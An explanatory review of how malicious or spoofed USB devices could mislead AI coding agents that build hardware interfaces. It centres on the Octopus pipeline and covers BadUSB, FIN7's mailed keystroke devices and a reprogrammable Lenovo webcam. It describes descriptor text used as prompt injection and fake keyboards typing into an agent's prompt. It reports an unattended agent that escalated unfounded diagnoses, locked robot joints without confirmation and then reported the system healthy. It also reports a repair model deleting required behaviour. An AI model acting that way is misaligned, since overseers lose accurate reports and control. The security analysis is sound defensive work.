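# Malicious and spoofed hardware devices attached to AI systems: attacks and defences

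## How a computer recognises attached hardware, and what changes when an AI does it

A peripheral is a device, such as a keyboard, camera, storage drive or robot arm, that someone attaches to a computer to add a function. A malicious peripheral works against the computer or its owner, either because its maker designed it that way or because someone altered it later. Many are also spoofed, meaning that they report a false identity, function or source for their data. Much of the research on malicious peripherals concerns the Universal Serial Bus (USB), the standard used by most sockets on an ordinary laptop.

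A language model with access to a computer can now identify a new device, write the software that operates it, and act on the data the device returns. A malicious device can interfere with each of these tasks by exploiting a weakness that predates such models. *Defending against malicious peripherals with Cinch* (Angel, Wahby and colleagues, 2015) traces USB's insecurity to the assumption that hardware may be faulty but is never hostile. That assumption shapes how a computer responds when someone first plugs a device in.

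### From the plug to the first picture

When a webcam is plugged into a computer's USB port, the computer is the host. A chip inside it, the host controller, starts every transfer, so a USB device may transmit only when the controller polls it. The cable supplies power, and the camera starts its firmware, the program stored inside it. The host detects the camera through a voltage change on the data pins. It then begins enumeration, the exchange in which a computer requests information that identifies a newly attached device.

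*How does USB stack enumerate a device?* (Borve, 2009) describes the Windows 7 procedure in sixteen steps, the first seven of which are compulsory. Windows waits until the connection has been steady for at least 100 milliseconds, then resets the port. The camera now answers at address 0, which every new device uses, so each controller has to take new devices one at a time. Windows first requests the camera's description just to learn how large a packet the camera accepts. It then resets the port again, assigns the camera its own address and requests the full description, followed by a list of the camera's functions and some optional text such as a product name. If an early request keeps failing, Windows retries three times and then lists the camera as an "Unknown Device".

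Engineers call each block of this information a descriptor: data that a USB device sends about itself. Apache's public code repository holds a complete listing for one Microsoft webcam, the LifeCam Show. Its main fields are these:

| Field | Value the camera sends | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor ID | 045e | Number for the maker |
| Product ID | 0729 | Number for the model |
| Manufacturer name | Microsoft | Text for people to read |
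| Product name | Microsoft® LifeCam Show(TM) | Text for people to read |
| Serial number | none | Would tell two identical cameras apart |
| Maximum power | 320 mA | Current the camera may draw |
| Interfaces 0 and 1 | class 14, video | Camera control and picture stream |
| Interfaces 2 and 3 | class 1, audio | Microphone |
| Interface 4 | class 3, keyboard | Key presses |

The camera's firmware supplies every value in the middle column. The top two are the vendor and product numbers, usually written together as VID:PID (here 045e:0729). Microchip's *USB Descriptors* explains that the USB standards body assigns the vendor number to a manufacturer, and the manufacturer picks the product number. But the host doesn't check the device against the standards body's register during enumeration. The checks Borve describes concern format, so a false name of the correct length passes. Windows confirms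 that a descriptor is long enough and of the right type, and it discards a serial number that contains a comma or an unprintable character.

The keyboard in the last row is a genuine part of the camera, and presumably serves a button on the case. Products that combine several functions in this way are common. *SoK*, a survey of USB attacks and defences by Tian, Scaife and colleagues, gives the example of a headset that includes a keyboard interface for its volume buttons. A host therefore cannot treat an unexpected keyboard as proof of malice.

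Next the host needs a driver, the program on the computer that talks to the device. In Linux each driver carries a list of the devices it can serve, and according to the Linux kernel documentation's *USB hotplugging*, an entry can match on vendor and product ID or on the class of an interface. Novell's *Drivers, Kernel Modules, and Devices* shows the string that the kernel composes for a USB mouse:

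`usb:v046DpC03Ed2000dc00dsc00dp00ic03isc01ip02`

The string starts with the vendor (046D) and the product (C03E), and "ic03" near the end gives interface class 3. The system looks for a driver whose list contains a match. Windows matches identifiers in much the same way, and Microsoft's *Identifiers for USB devices* describes how its bus driver builds them from values in the descriptors. Both systems choose a driver by looking up values in a table, and those values come from the device itself.

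Once the driver has loaded, it selects one of the device's configurations. If the device has several functions, the host assigns a driver to each interface. The LifeCam Show's video interface starts in an idle setting with no data channel. The video driver picks a picture format from the camera's list, which runs up to 1600 by 1200 pixels for compressed video. It then switches the interface to one of seven settings that have a data channel, and the first frames arrive.

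### Why devices work at once

The owner of the webcam didn't have to install anything because the webcam reports an interface class, a code for one of its functions. *Defined Class Codes*, the official list from the USB standards body USB-IF, assigns 03h to human interface devices (keyboards and mice), 08h to storage and 0Eh (14 in decimal) to video. One generic driver can then serve every product in a class. Microsoft includes such drivers in Windows and loads them automatically, so any device reporting class 0Eh gets Usbvideo.sys, and a new company's camera can work within seconds on a computer several years old. Microsoft advises manufacturers not to write their own drivers for the classes it covers, and lists having no driver to write or maintain among the advantages of using its video driver.

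An attacker benefits from the same arrangement, because practically any computer already has a keyboard driver for a hostile device that reports class 3. Angel and colleagues point out that devices report their own identity and capabilities without authentication, and that operating systems often activate a new device without asking the user. The operating system therefore cannot tell which device the user meant to connect. It cannot even tell whether a person connected anything, because a malicious device already on the bus can simulate a new connection.

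The designers of USB long regarded security as other people's responsibility. Tian and colleagues found that the word "security" does not appear in the USB 1.x specifications. They also quote a 2014 statement in which the USB-IF argued that corrupting a device would require physical access to it and told consumers to make sure their devices came from a trusted source. By 2016 the USB-IF had introduced an authentication specification for the newer Type-C connector, but it does not protect older devices that lack it. For nearly every device now in use, plug-and-play convenience depends on the descriptor being true.

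### What a coding agent adds

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands, write files and install software. It works in a loop with a surrounding program, often called a harness: the model writes a command as text, the harness runs it and returns the output as text, and the model chooses its next command. *Octopus Protocol* (Simeon, Wei and Fan, 2026) used such an agent for hardware onboarding, the work of identifying a new device and building the software that lets an agent use it. In five consecutive runs on one workstation, the agent correctly identified an attached Microsoft webcam every time, with a recorded confidence of 1.0. The evidence for that confidence was the camera's USB descriptor, and another device sending the same descriptor would have given the agent the same evidence. This last point is an inference from the design, since *Octopus Protocol* reports no trial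 with a spoofed device.

Agents commonly reach hardware through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a program, called the server, offers tools that a language model can call. An AI application requests the server's list of tools, the model selects one (say, a tool that takes a photograph) and fills in its inputs, and the server runs the code and returns the result to the model. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the AI company Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024, and its latest version dates from July 2026. MCP standardises how an application finds and calls tools, but Simeon and colleagues observe that it doesn't specify how the server for a physical device is created. Their agent writes the server itself.

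A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text (or as images, for models that accept them), and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in data that the model will read, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them as though its user had written them. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) advise treating anything a tool considers external as potentially untrusted. They also concede that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network in one deployment and anything beyond the local machine in another. A USB camera is hard to classify because it is part of the local machine under both definitions, but a stranger may have written its firmware, and what it films comes from outside.

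The agent also changes which parts of a descriptor matter. Conventionally, the operating system relies on the numbers and class codes, and the Linux USB project describes the text fields as optional, human-readable information. A misleading product name might fool a person looking at a menu, but it would seldom change what the operating system did. An agent reads the product name as language, searches the web for it and writes code based on what it finds.

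### Where a device can mislead an AI system

A device can mislead an AI system through its identity, its text, the driver that someone builds or chooses for it, or its data. Security researchers demonstrated false identities long before coding agents existed. For now, the effect of each of these four on an agent can only be inferred from how systems such as Octopus work.

Identifying the device is the first step, and any error in it carries into the later ones. Octopus passes each stage's result to the next as a file, without the earlier conversation, so a wrong identification would reach the code-writing stage as an established fact.

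Text includes the names and serial number in the descriptors, and anything readable that the device sends later, such as files on a drive. It can do harm even if the device doesn't fake its identity, because a real camera with one altered string would be enough. Borve's rules for serial numbers allow 255 bytes at two bytes per character, and they permit letters, spaces and full stops. That leaves about 126 characters, which is enough for a complete English instruction if it contains no comma.

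An operating system looks up the driver for a device, but an agent has to judge how to get one, and may download a public library or write new code. A device that influences the agent's searches could lead it to the wrong library. If the agent writes its own driver, the code has to safely handle input that breaks the rules, which human programmers have often failed to do. Angel and colleagues found that more than half of the USB driver vulnerabilities in the public CVE database came from mishandling transfers that violated the standard.

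A device can send false data even when its identity is accurate, its text is harmless and its driver is sound. A camera, for example, can return pictures of something that is not in front of it. Octopus can give the model the current camera frame as evidence of whether the hardware is in order. The same agent may also have tools that drive motors, with no check outside the model on individual commands, so a false picture could lead to a physical movement.

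A fifth route is direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write the computer's memory without going through the processor. An attack by this route does not need to deceive the model. The USB host controller and expansion cards such as network adapters have DMA, but an ordinary USB camera does not. Angel and colleagues write that a successful DMA attack defeats essentially all software security measures, because the attacker can copy secrets out of memory and modify running programs, including the core of the operating system. On an AI system those programs would include the agent's harness, so an attacker could change the agent's commands after the model had produced them. The usual protection is an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach. Hardware attacks that need no attached device that announces itself, such as flipping bits in stored model weights,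 are a separate subject.

### Who the attackers are

Someone with brief physical access can plug in a device or swap one for another. Often the attacker does not even have to enter the building, because people plug in devices they find. Tian and colleagues recount a 2006 penetration test in which people plugged 75% of the USB drives scattered near a workplace into company computers within three days. In a later experiment they describe, finders picked up 98% of the planted drives and opened files on 45% of them. These figures probably overstate the risk for other hardware, since people may be less curious about a stray camera than about a storage drive.

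An attacker can tamper with a device at the factory or in transit. Angel and colleagues cite cases of intelligence agencies intercepting shipments and altering the contents, and they list conference giveaways as another means of delivery. The owner of a purchased device expects it and attaches it deliberately, so neither a locked server room nor a rule against plugging in strange devices gives any protection.

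The remaining attacker remotely reprograms a device that is already attached. This requires control of some software on the host and a device that accepts new firmware without checking its origin, which Tian and colleagues describe as a general weakness of USB devices. The whole operation could run remotely, though this is an inference from the missing check. The attacker would gain persistence, because wiping the computer's disk does not change the camera's firmware, and the camera may later be moved to another machine.

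## How an AI agent turns an unfamiliar device into a working interface

Octopus gives a coding agent five documents, 365 lines in all, with general instructions for finding hardware, identifying it and building an interface to it. It contains no device drivers. The agent follows the instructions on the user's own computer and writes whatever code that computer needs. Simeon, Fan and Wei (2026) even call the documents the program in *The coding agent is the software*.

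A small conventional program, the orchestrator, starts the agent on each document in turn and checks that the expected output file has appeared. Simeon and colleagues deliberately gave the orchestrator no way to evaluate the file's contents.

### From a list of hardware to a running server

An AI agent builds the interface in five stages. A daemon, a program that runs in the background, then keeps it working through two more stages, WATCH and HEAL.

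| Stage | Input | Output | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | The computer, examined with tools it already has | List of everything the operating system can see | Output file exists |
| IDENTIFY | PROBE's list and web searches | Identity and capabilities of each device, with a confidence score | Output file exists |
| INTERFACE | IDENTIFY's file | Definition of each tool and its inputs | Output file exists |
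| SERVE | INTERFACE's definitions | A Python program that acts as the MCP server | Output file exists |
| DEPLOY | The server program | A running server and the settings for connecting to it | Program's syntax |
| WATCH | The server's log, and camera frames if available | Health report | Fixed report format |
| HEAL | The health report and the server program | A repaired program, or an order to repeat discovery | Program's syntax |

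PROBE collects far more than is needed. One run on the team's main test workstation returned 154 entries, including Wi-Fi networks in range. IDENTIFY cut these to nine, using the descriptors, the drivers that the operating system had loaded and a web search on the combination of clues. Its rule is to name the product rather than the chip inside it, because the same USB chip may be used in a robot arm, a sensor board or a 3D printer. The agent also records how it reached each identification so that a person can audit it later, but no stage waits for that audit.

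INTERFACE turns each capability into a tool, for example one that takes a photograph in a chosen format. The instructions forbid tools that pass raw bytes or shell commands straight to a device. SERVE then writes the code behind the tools, typically 470 to 610 lines, with locks that stop two calls from using the same connection at once. DEPLOY installs the libraries this code needs, checks its syntax and starts the server.

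When a stage fails, it is retried, and the agent receives the end of the failed attempt's log. The agent may edit the stage's instructions if they appear to have caused the failure, and the orchestrator logs any edit. Since the log can contain text from a device, a device that can make a stage fail might also influence how the agent rewrites its own instructions. This risk is inferred from the design, and the five main test runs needed no retries.

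HEAL handles five kinds of fault. It installs missing libraries, rewrites broken tools, repairs corrupted files and restarts dead servers. If a device has reappeared at a different address, HEAL leaves the code alone and has the daemon run PROBE and IDENTIFY again. HEAL makes a backup before it changes anything and never deletes a tool.

This maintenance proved necessary on the main workstation, where DEPLOY once installed the image library OpenCV without any error and every automatic check passed, yet every camera tool failed when called. WATCH found the problem in the log, HEAL installed a different build of the library, and the camera was working 58 seconds after detection.

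### What the trials measured

Simeon and colleagues ran the pipeline five times from scratch on that workstation, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model. All five runs finished on the first attempt, in 204 to 308 seconds, with a median of 268. A run counted as a success if the pipeline completed and the server responded to a request for its list of tools. This is a modest standard because a server can list tools that do not work, as the OpenCV episode shows.

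The five servers offered 46 tools in total, 5 to 13 per run, all with properly typed inputs. The team also called the camera tools from a separate program and received 1920 by 1080 pixel pictures. WATCH could describe what the pictures showed, so the tools were not just returning black frames in the right format.

Coverage was weaker. Run 1 produced at least one working tool for four of the eight devices (50%) that the team had listed in advance as ones the pipeline should handle. The figure rises to 67% without the Bluetooth and Wi-Fi interfaces, which the agent had deliberately classed as infrastructure. The pipeline missed storage, although it found storage on a Raspberry Pi with the same instructions. It also completed once each on the Pi, a MacBook and a Windows machine. On the Mac it used Apple's tools and audio system, which the instructions never mention.

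Identification was among the most stable results. The agent named the webcam, a Microsoft LifeCam Studio, correctly in every run, but the names it gave its tools varied so much that the 46 tools had 41 different names. Simeon and colleagues consider this variation acceptable because the parts that had to be correct were correct every time. However, every device in these trials had true descriptors, so the results do not show how the agent handles false ones. The confidence score does not resolve this, because the model writes it and a score of 1.0 for a descriptor match makes no allowance for the descriptor being false.

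### Visible devices and identifiable devices

A computer can see that something is attached without having any way to tell what it is. A robot arm connected through a USB-to-serial adapter may appear only as a serial port with a vendor and product ID, and a sensor board with the same adapter would look identical. Simeon and colleagues argue that further reasoning cannot recover information that the evidence doesn't contain. They use the term "semantic observability" for how far the evidence available to the operating system, together with public documentation, reveals a device's identity and uses. They divide hardware into three tiers according to how much a person has to add:

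| Tier | Example | What the computer can see | What a person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Webcam, audio | Identity and capabilities | Nothing |
| 2 | SO-ARM101 robot arm | A serial connection | A name |
| 3 | Custom camera rail | A serial connection | A full description |

A name is enough in Tier 2 because the agent can look up the arm's public documentation. The rail in Tier 3 is a one-off built by the team, so there is nothing to look up, and someone has to explain which commands it accepts and how far it may safely move. Given that description, the pipeline identified the rail, wrote three tools for it and moved it. The tested arm fell somewhere between the two tiers because its stored description, or profile, also recorded that one motor was disabled and that another joint needed rest periods to stay cool, neither of which can be inferred from the name.

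The tiers measure how much information a device reveals, not whether that information is true. A spoofed webcam with a complete, well-copied descriptor would rank as more observable than a genuine circuit board that reports only a serial chip. Tier 1 is the most convenient tier and, by inference, the most exposed to spoofing, because no person supplies information that could contradict the device. Simeon and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask the user one question whenever the evidence leaves a device's identity uncertain, but a good copy would leave no uncertainty to trigger the question.

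### How much of the evidence the robot arm supplies

According to Simeon and colleagues, Octopus applies its stored profile for the SO-ARM101 robot arm only if two conditions are met. PROBE must have found a CH340 (1a86:7523) or CH343 (1a86:55d3) USB-to-serial chip, and the surrounding data must refer to Feetech or STS3215 (the maker and model of the arm's motors), LeRobot (a robotics software package) or the arm itself. Otherwise, the agent must record the device as unknown.

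The team made the rule so that a profile can't add hardware that isn't there. This guards against a model that guesses too eagerly, but not against a device that misreports its identity, because the chip number is a VID:PID, which the device itself supplies.

The paper doesn't define "surrounding data", so it is less clear where the names come from. An ordinary CH340 adapter may report the product name "USB Serial" and no maker. The name for a genuine arm may therefore well come from the computer, for instance from calibration files that LeRobot left there. In that case a spoofed device needs only the chip number, and any harmless hobby board with the same chip would also pass for a robot arm on that computer. If the text in the descriptor counts as surrounding data, a device with programmable firmware can supply both the number and the name. Judging from the wording of the rule, an attacker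 could satisfy it either way without owning a robot arm.

After the pipeline finishes, an optional step for the arm provides better evidence by moving the joints and checking that they physically moved, rather than relying on the arm's acknowledgement of the command. A fake arm could invent joint positions, but it would have trouble producing a matching change in a separate camera's picture. However, the step is meant to test the generated tools, so by the time it runs, Octopus is already sending motor commands to a device it has identified by a number and a name.

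### A spoofed camera, stage by stage

Suppose someone attaches a device whose firmware copies the LifeCam Studio's descriptor and sends ordinary-looking pictures. This example is inferred entirely from the published design.

PROBE would list the copy exactly as it lists the original camera. IDENTIFY would find the same match it found in all five runs, and its web search would probably reinforce the mistake by returning genuine pages about the original that agree with the copied descriptor. These pages would look like independent confirmation, even though the search terms came from the device.

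INTERFACE, which never receives PROBE's raw list, would accept the identification. SERVE would write correct code for a LifeCam, and DEPLOY would find no syntax errors in it. In their technical post, Simeon and colleagues give `lifecam_studio_capture_image` as an example of a generated tool name. Any AI agent that later connects to the server would see a name like that and have no reason to check where it came from.

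WATCH would detect successful calls and plausible pictures. A cruder fake that could not deliver pictures would cause errors in the log, but all five faults on HEAL's list are based on the assumption that the device is genuine, so HEAL would probably rewrite the capture tool or restart the server. The agent can mark a fault as failed or fatal in the health report to alert a person, but it would have to think of a fake device on its own, because the list doesn't mention one.

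An attacker could also build a device that works properly at first, then disconnects and returns with a different descriptor. The daemon may well treat this as a device that has moved. It would then repeat PROBE and IDENTIFY and patch the running server at a time the attacker chose, with nobody present. This branch can be triggered by weak evidence. It ran in two of the reported runs, and no device had moved in either (in one, INTERFACE had left out the camera).

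The design limits what the impostor gains. The agent's instructions forbid pass-through tools, so a fake camera ends up with a camera's tools and can supply pictures but cannot accept arbitrary commands. The orchestrator doesn't enforce these instructions, so the limit holds only as long as the agent follows them.

### Eleven hours without supervision

After setting up the robot arm, Simeon and colleagues left the daemon running unattended for 11 hours and 17 minutes, with a check every 300 seconds. Nothing happened for the first four hours. The daemon then detected missing log entries, correctly diagnosed that the server was crashing silently, and fixed the problem over five repair episodes.

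The motor in the arm's elbow really was running hot, and the agent at first responded sensibly by limiting its torque, adjusting its control settings and enforcing rest periods. But over the next 19 episodes (2 hours and 36 minutes), the agent kept tightening these limits and never relaxed them. Its diagnosis grew from one hot joint to sheared gears and tiny structural fractures, and finally to a risk of fire. It then disabled and locked three joints. For the last 1 hour and 27 minutes it reported that the system was healthy, because it had switched off every joint that could report a fault.

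The data supported almost none of this. The motors report only position, load, voltage and temperature, and the camera pointed at the arm showed nothing to support the diagnosis. Simeon and colleagues trace the failure to the daemon's memory, a running summary that the agent both writes and reads. Each episode started from the conclusions of the previous one, and the design had no step for withdrawing them. The model did receive the current camera frame, but only as one more item beside the accumulated notes.

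They propose giving direct observation priority over notes, citing the reading behind every claim, letting claims expire unless new evidence supports them, and requiring a person to confirm any irreversible action. They have not implemented any of these measures.

There was no attacker in this run, but it suggests what one could do. A device that reported a single false temperature might start the same escalation, and the notes could keep the alarm going after the readings had returned to normal. Simeon and colleagues write that the outcome was harmless only because the agent happened to err towards caution. Falsely low temperature readings might instead lead an agent to loosen its limits. One run on one arm cannot show how often any of this would happen.

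The proposed remedy, trusting observations over notes, corrects false beliefs that the agent reached through its own reasoning, but it doesn't help when a spoofed device supplies false observations. The agent would then need a second source that the attacker doesn't control, such as a separately purchased camera or a thermometer on another connection.

Other systems besides Octopus trust stored records they shouldn't. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a forged entry to a saved session and resumed it in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. All three loaded the entry as a message from the user.

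The run also departed from Octopus's design, which is meant to refer faults outside HEAL's list to a person. The 19 thermal episodes were outside the list, but the agent dealt with them itself. In the technical post, Simeon and colleagues had said that Octopus does not write safety code and that the system won't have thermal limits unless they are in the instructions. In this run, however, the unattended agent wrote some safety code when a motor got hot.

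### Who can command the hardware

Simeon and colleagues describe their security boundary as "reachability is authorization". Anyone who can reach the server can use every tool on it, including tools that drive motors. Octopus has three settings for who can reach the server. The narrowest admits only programs on the same computer, the default accepts connections from the local network, and the widest gives the server a public internet address. The technical post is misleading about the default, because one passage calls the server "localhost-only" while another gives its address as 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections on all the computer's network interfaces.

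Visitors to the project's website, Octopus' *Universal agentic hardware control* (2026), can move a real robot arm in the team's apartment. The sample command that sends the arm to its rest position contains no password or key. This open access is intentional for a demonstration, but an owner who published a home camera by the same method would give the same access to anyone who learned the address.

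Simeon and colleagues say they left the missing check out of scope because Octopus produces an ordinary MCP server, and anyone can put a separate checking program in front of it. The profiles do limit movement and temperature, but those limits protect the arm from damage and don't restrict who may use it.

The Octopus paper acknowledges that the system validates its generated code but never verifies it. Octopus checks for correct syntax and well-formed tool definitions, but does not prove that the code does what it should with the hardware. For comparison, the paper mentions Termite-2, an earlier system that derived drivers by formal methods but took about a week per specification and needed a complete model of the device in advance. Even such a proof would assume that the device behaves as modelled, which a hostile device may not do.

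The stated boundary covers only callers to the server. No comparable boundary separates the agent from the devices, even though the agent reads their descriptors while it has shell access. Li and colleagues found that coding agents by default act with the full authority of the user who started them, whichever input prompted the action.

### Systems that start from a person's description

In most related systems, a person has already done the work of IDENTIFY. *Device Context Protocol* (2026) uses a hand-written list of a device's operations with their units and permitted ranges, *LoopHIL* (2026) relies on a profile and a driver for each device, and *DS2Agent* (2026) uses device models that include a source for their facts. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed "InstrumentCard" that lists what a laboratory instrument can do and its physical limits, but nobody has tested this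 design yet. Anthropic also wants a single system for lab machines and robots, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants AI agents to control lab machines and robots* (September 2026).

When a person writes the description, the device can't control its contents, but the description may still be applied to the wrong device. Software that selects the description by VID:PID will give a spoofed device the description of the product it imitates. A signature on an InstrumentCard shows who wrote the card, but not that the machine on the bench is the one it describes. Both of these limits are inferences.

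Writing descriptions and adapters is also slow, which explains the appeal of Octopus. Zhu and colleagues mention a Berkeley laboratory whose control software handles 28 devices of 16 types, with a hand-coded adapter for each type. A developer can instead supervise an agent that writes the code. TechRadar's *No driver, no problem* describes Kuber Mehta using Claude Code to build a Mac driver for a printer that supported only Windows. It took 30 to 40 prompts, partly because several of the model's assertions needed correcting. No developer supervises Octopus in this way during onboarding.

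*Wactorz* (Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the most similar system, in which a model also writes and repairs its own code for hardware such as cameras and lamps. Its defaults are stricter. The operator must consent to any software package that is not on an approved list, and the server accepts only local connections unless the owner sets a key. A filter also rejects generated code that tries to run shell commands or delete files, although Kasnesis and colleagues warn that code can evade the filter and that it is no substitute for isolation. Their demonstration used a laptop webcam that the user had named in the request, so it did not test whether the system can identify an unfamiliar device.

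The demonstration shows a weakness of automatic repair that probably applies to HEAL as well. A user asked for a program that would count people and divide by zero on reaching ten. The program crashed as expected, and the model repaired it by removing the division, so it ran again but no longer did what the user had asked. With a hostile device, the model could remove a safety check in the same way. For example, if a driver keeps stopping because it rejects malformed data, a model whose task is to keep it running may remove the check that rejects the data.

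## Devices that lie about what they are

Octopus and the operating system it runs on both identify a USB device by its descriptor, which the device's firmware writes. An attacker who can replace that firmware can therefore choose the device's identity. Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell of SRLabs, a German security research company, demonstrated this attack in August 2014 and called it BadUSB. The abstract of their talk, Black Hat's *BadUSB* (2014), describes a full takeover of a computer from a USB device and a self-copying USB virus that the defences of the time could not detect.

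### How a storage stick becomes a keyboard

A storage stick has memory for the owner's files and a controller chip that runs its own firmware. According to SRLabs' *USB peripherals can turn against their users*, widely used controller chips, including those in storage sticks, have no protection against reprogramming.

Replacement firmware can keep a USB stick's storage interface and add a keyboard interface, and the computer then loads a driver for each. The owner still finds the expected files on the stick, but the keyboard interface can send keystrokes that copy files or install malware. The computer carries these out with the permissions of the logged-in user.

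The stick can also present itself as a network adapter and change the computer's DNS setting, which determines where the computer looks up websites' network addresses. An attacker who controls those lookups can redirect traffic. By inference, this could disrupt an agent that researches unfamiliar hardware on the web, although a forged copy of an encrypted site should fail the certificate check before it loads.

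The firmware can hide some functions until later. According to SC Magazine, a security trade publication, Nohl said that a USB device can have several descriptors and can "deregister and register again as a different device". A stick could therefore pass an inspection as plain storage and add the keyboard later. SRLabs also describes a stick that detects when a computer is starting up and supplies a small virus that runs before the operating system does.

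The descriptor cannot expose any of this, because a reprogrammed stick sends the same kind of data as a legitimate product that combines storage with a few buttons. Malware scanners don't help, since they can read the files on a stick but not its firmware. Watching the device's behaviour is also unreliable, because a stick that turns into a keyboard looks much like a user plugging in a keyboard.

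A fake keyboard could be especially harmful on a computer that runs a coding agent. Its keystrokes go to the active window, and if that window is the agent's prompt, the agent receives them as a message from its user, so the attacker would not have to hide an instruction inside other data. This is an inference from how keyboards and agents work.

### The other ways a USB device can attack

The survey by Tian and colleagues sorts attacks by layer, from the people who use a device down to the electrical signals in its cable. BadUSB falls into one of the survey's eight classes.

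| Layer | Class of attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Outsider threats | Leaving infected sticks for employees to find |
| Human | Insider threats | An employee copying secret files to a drive |
| Application | Code injection | The Stuxnet worm spreading on storage drives |
| Application | Data extraction | Malware recording a user through a webcam |
| Transport | Protocol masquerading | A storage stick with a hidden keyboard |
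| Transport | Protocol corruption | Malformed messages that exploit a faulty driver |
| Physical | Signal eavesdropping | A keylogger between a keyboard and its port |
| Physical | Signal injection | A "USB Killer" that damages a computer with 200-volt pulses |

Protocol masquerading is the only class that always involves a false or hidden function. An agent that identified every device perfectly would still be exposed to the other classes. For example, an automated testing tool found more than 40 bugs in Linux's USB drivers in 2017, and attackers can exploit some flaws of this kind during enumeration, before an agent can read the descriptor.

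Real attacks often combine classes. Tian and colleagues place TURNIPSCHOOL in three of the eight. It is a USB cable with a radio transmitter hidden in the plastic around its connector. The transmitter registers with the computer alongside the device the user meant to connect, and software on the computer can use it to send data out or receive commands. All of this follows the USB protocol, so a defence that only looks for malformed traffic would miss it.

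The survey also explains why careful buying is a weak defence. Consumers can't tell who made a USB device or who has handled it, so they can't follow the standards body's advice to use only trusted sources.

### Keyboards sent by post

The criminal group FIN7 mailed malicious USB devices disguised as storage sticks to American companies, according to an FBI warning summarised by the US health department's cybersecurity centre, HC3 (2022). The packages went to transport and insurance companies from August 2021 and to defence companies from that November. Some appeared to come from the health department and included a letter about COVID-19 guidelines. Others appeared to come from Amazon and included a forged thank-you note and a counterfeit gift card.

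The FBI's warning, *FIN7 Cyber Actors Target US Businesses Through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks* (2022), dates the first mailings the FBI knew of to February 2020. In some of those cases, the criminals also emailed or phoned the recipients to press them to plug the device in. Later packages to shops, restaurants and hotels contained teddy bears or gift cards. The FBI mentions reports of "several packages" since August 2021, and some devices had the recipient's name written on them, so FIN7 probably chose its targets individually.

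Each device looked like a silver USB stick with a swivel cover. It contained a small programmable circuit board that registered as a keyboard and typed a command that downloaded malware from FIN7's server. The attackers then moved through the company's network until they had administrator rights, and installed ransomware.

HC3 describes these devices as drives containing malware "such as 'BadUSB'", but the FBI identifies them as a product that anyone can buy, so FIN7 didn't have to reprogram an ordinary USB stick. The descriptor was accurate, since the device identified itself as a keyboard and behaved as one. The case misled people, and the computer couldn't detect what the case looked like. A person could have spotted the mismatch by comparing the object in their hand with the computer's device list, but few people would think to do that before the typing started.

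Companies that had disabled removable storage were still vulnerable, because their computers recognised the devices as keyboards. The FBI advised them to set an alert for the vendor and product numbers that the devices reported, which belong to a hobbyist circuit board. The alert would catch another mailing of the same product, but Tian and colleagues point out that an attacker can reprogram these numbers, so it would miss anyone who took that small step.

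### Webcams that change after purchase

FIN7's victims could have been suspicious of a device they had not expected. In August 2025 Jesse Michael and Mickey Shkatov of the hardware security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could do similar harm with a webcam the owner had bought and installed. Eclypsium's *badcam now weaponizing linux webcams* names two affected models, the Lenovo 510 FHD and the Lenovo Performance FHD.

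Both cameras run Linux on a two-core processor from the Chinese company SigmaStar. Linux's USB gadget feature lets a device present itself to the computer it is plugged into as a storage drive, a network adapter or a keyboard. The cameras also accepted new firmware without checking its signature, the cryptographic proof of who issued it. An attacker could replace the firmware so that the camera still delivers a picture but also presents itself as a keyboard. The update travels over the ordinary USB connection, so the attacker doesn't have to open the case.

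Eclypsium describes two ways to get such a camera onto a victim's computer. An attacker can alter a camera and then send it to the victim or attach it in person, or can break into the computer remotely and reprogram the camera already connected to it. The remote method works only if the attacker can already run code on the computer, so a flawed webcam does not let a stranger on the internet into a clean machine. Once reprogrammed, though, the camera can type the malware back in after the owner has wiped the disk and reinstalled the operating system.

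The public vulnerability record, OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4371* (2025), describes the attacker more narrowly, as someone "with physical access". That assumption lowers the severity score to 6.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the standard formula. The score would be 7.8 if the attacker were a program already running on the computer with an ordinary user's rights. Eclypsium's account supports the higher score, because software can make the computer send the update. GCVE (2025), another copy of the record, listed no known exploitation as of 19 August 2025.

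Eclypsium told Lenovo about the flaw on 21 March 2025. Lenovo worked with SigmaStar on a fix and had released firmware version 4.8.0, with a new installation tool, by the time of the public talk on 8 August. The update should protect a clean camera, provided the camera itself now checks signatures, since an attacker would not use Lenovo's installer. It may not fix a camera that an attacker has already reprogrammed, because the malicious firmware would receive the update and could falsely report that it was installed. Both caveats are inferences.

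Eclypsium was probably not the first to show how to weaponise an ordinary USB device that was already attached, although it says it knows of no earlier demonstration. The BadUSB researchers wrote in 2014 that malware could infect the controller chips of other devices connected to the same computer, and SRLabs (2014) listed webcams, hubs, card adapters and input devices as vulnerable types in a public wiki. The survey by Tian and colleagues includes iSeeYou, a firmware change that turns off a webcam's indicator light. Eclypsium's clearer contribution was to find the weakness in named products on sale and get it fixed.

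### Why an earlier check can go out of date

A check on a device's identity applies only to the firmware it had at the time. A reprogrammed camera looks the same and can report the same vendor and product numbers as before. It can also wait before presenting itself as a keyboard. The owner's reasons for trusting it (a reputable maker, a sealed box, a year of normal use) all apply to the firmware that was replaced.

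Judging from its published design, Octopus would probably not detect a hijacked camera that stayed connected and kept sending good pictures. Its daemon repeats the identification only when a device seems to have moved or to be missing from the server.

A cryptographic identity doesn't solve the problem if the firmware can still change. Tian and colleagues analysed the USB Type-C authentication standard with a program that checks security protocols, and found that successful authentication guaranteed a device's identity and original functions only if something had also verified the firmware. SRLabs' conclusion that infected computers and peripherals "can never be trusted again" is too strong for devices whose firmware cannot be rewritten or that accept only signed updates, but owners usually can't tell which devices those are.

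### Identifying a device from many clues

A language model can compare different kinds of clues and detect contradictions between them, so it should be harder to fool than an operating system's lookup table. Mahmood, Peddinti and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *What's on My Network?* on networked household devices such as cameras, speakers and televisions. Their model uses network records instead of USB descriptors, but most of its evidence likewise comes from the device it must identify.

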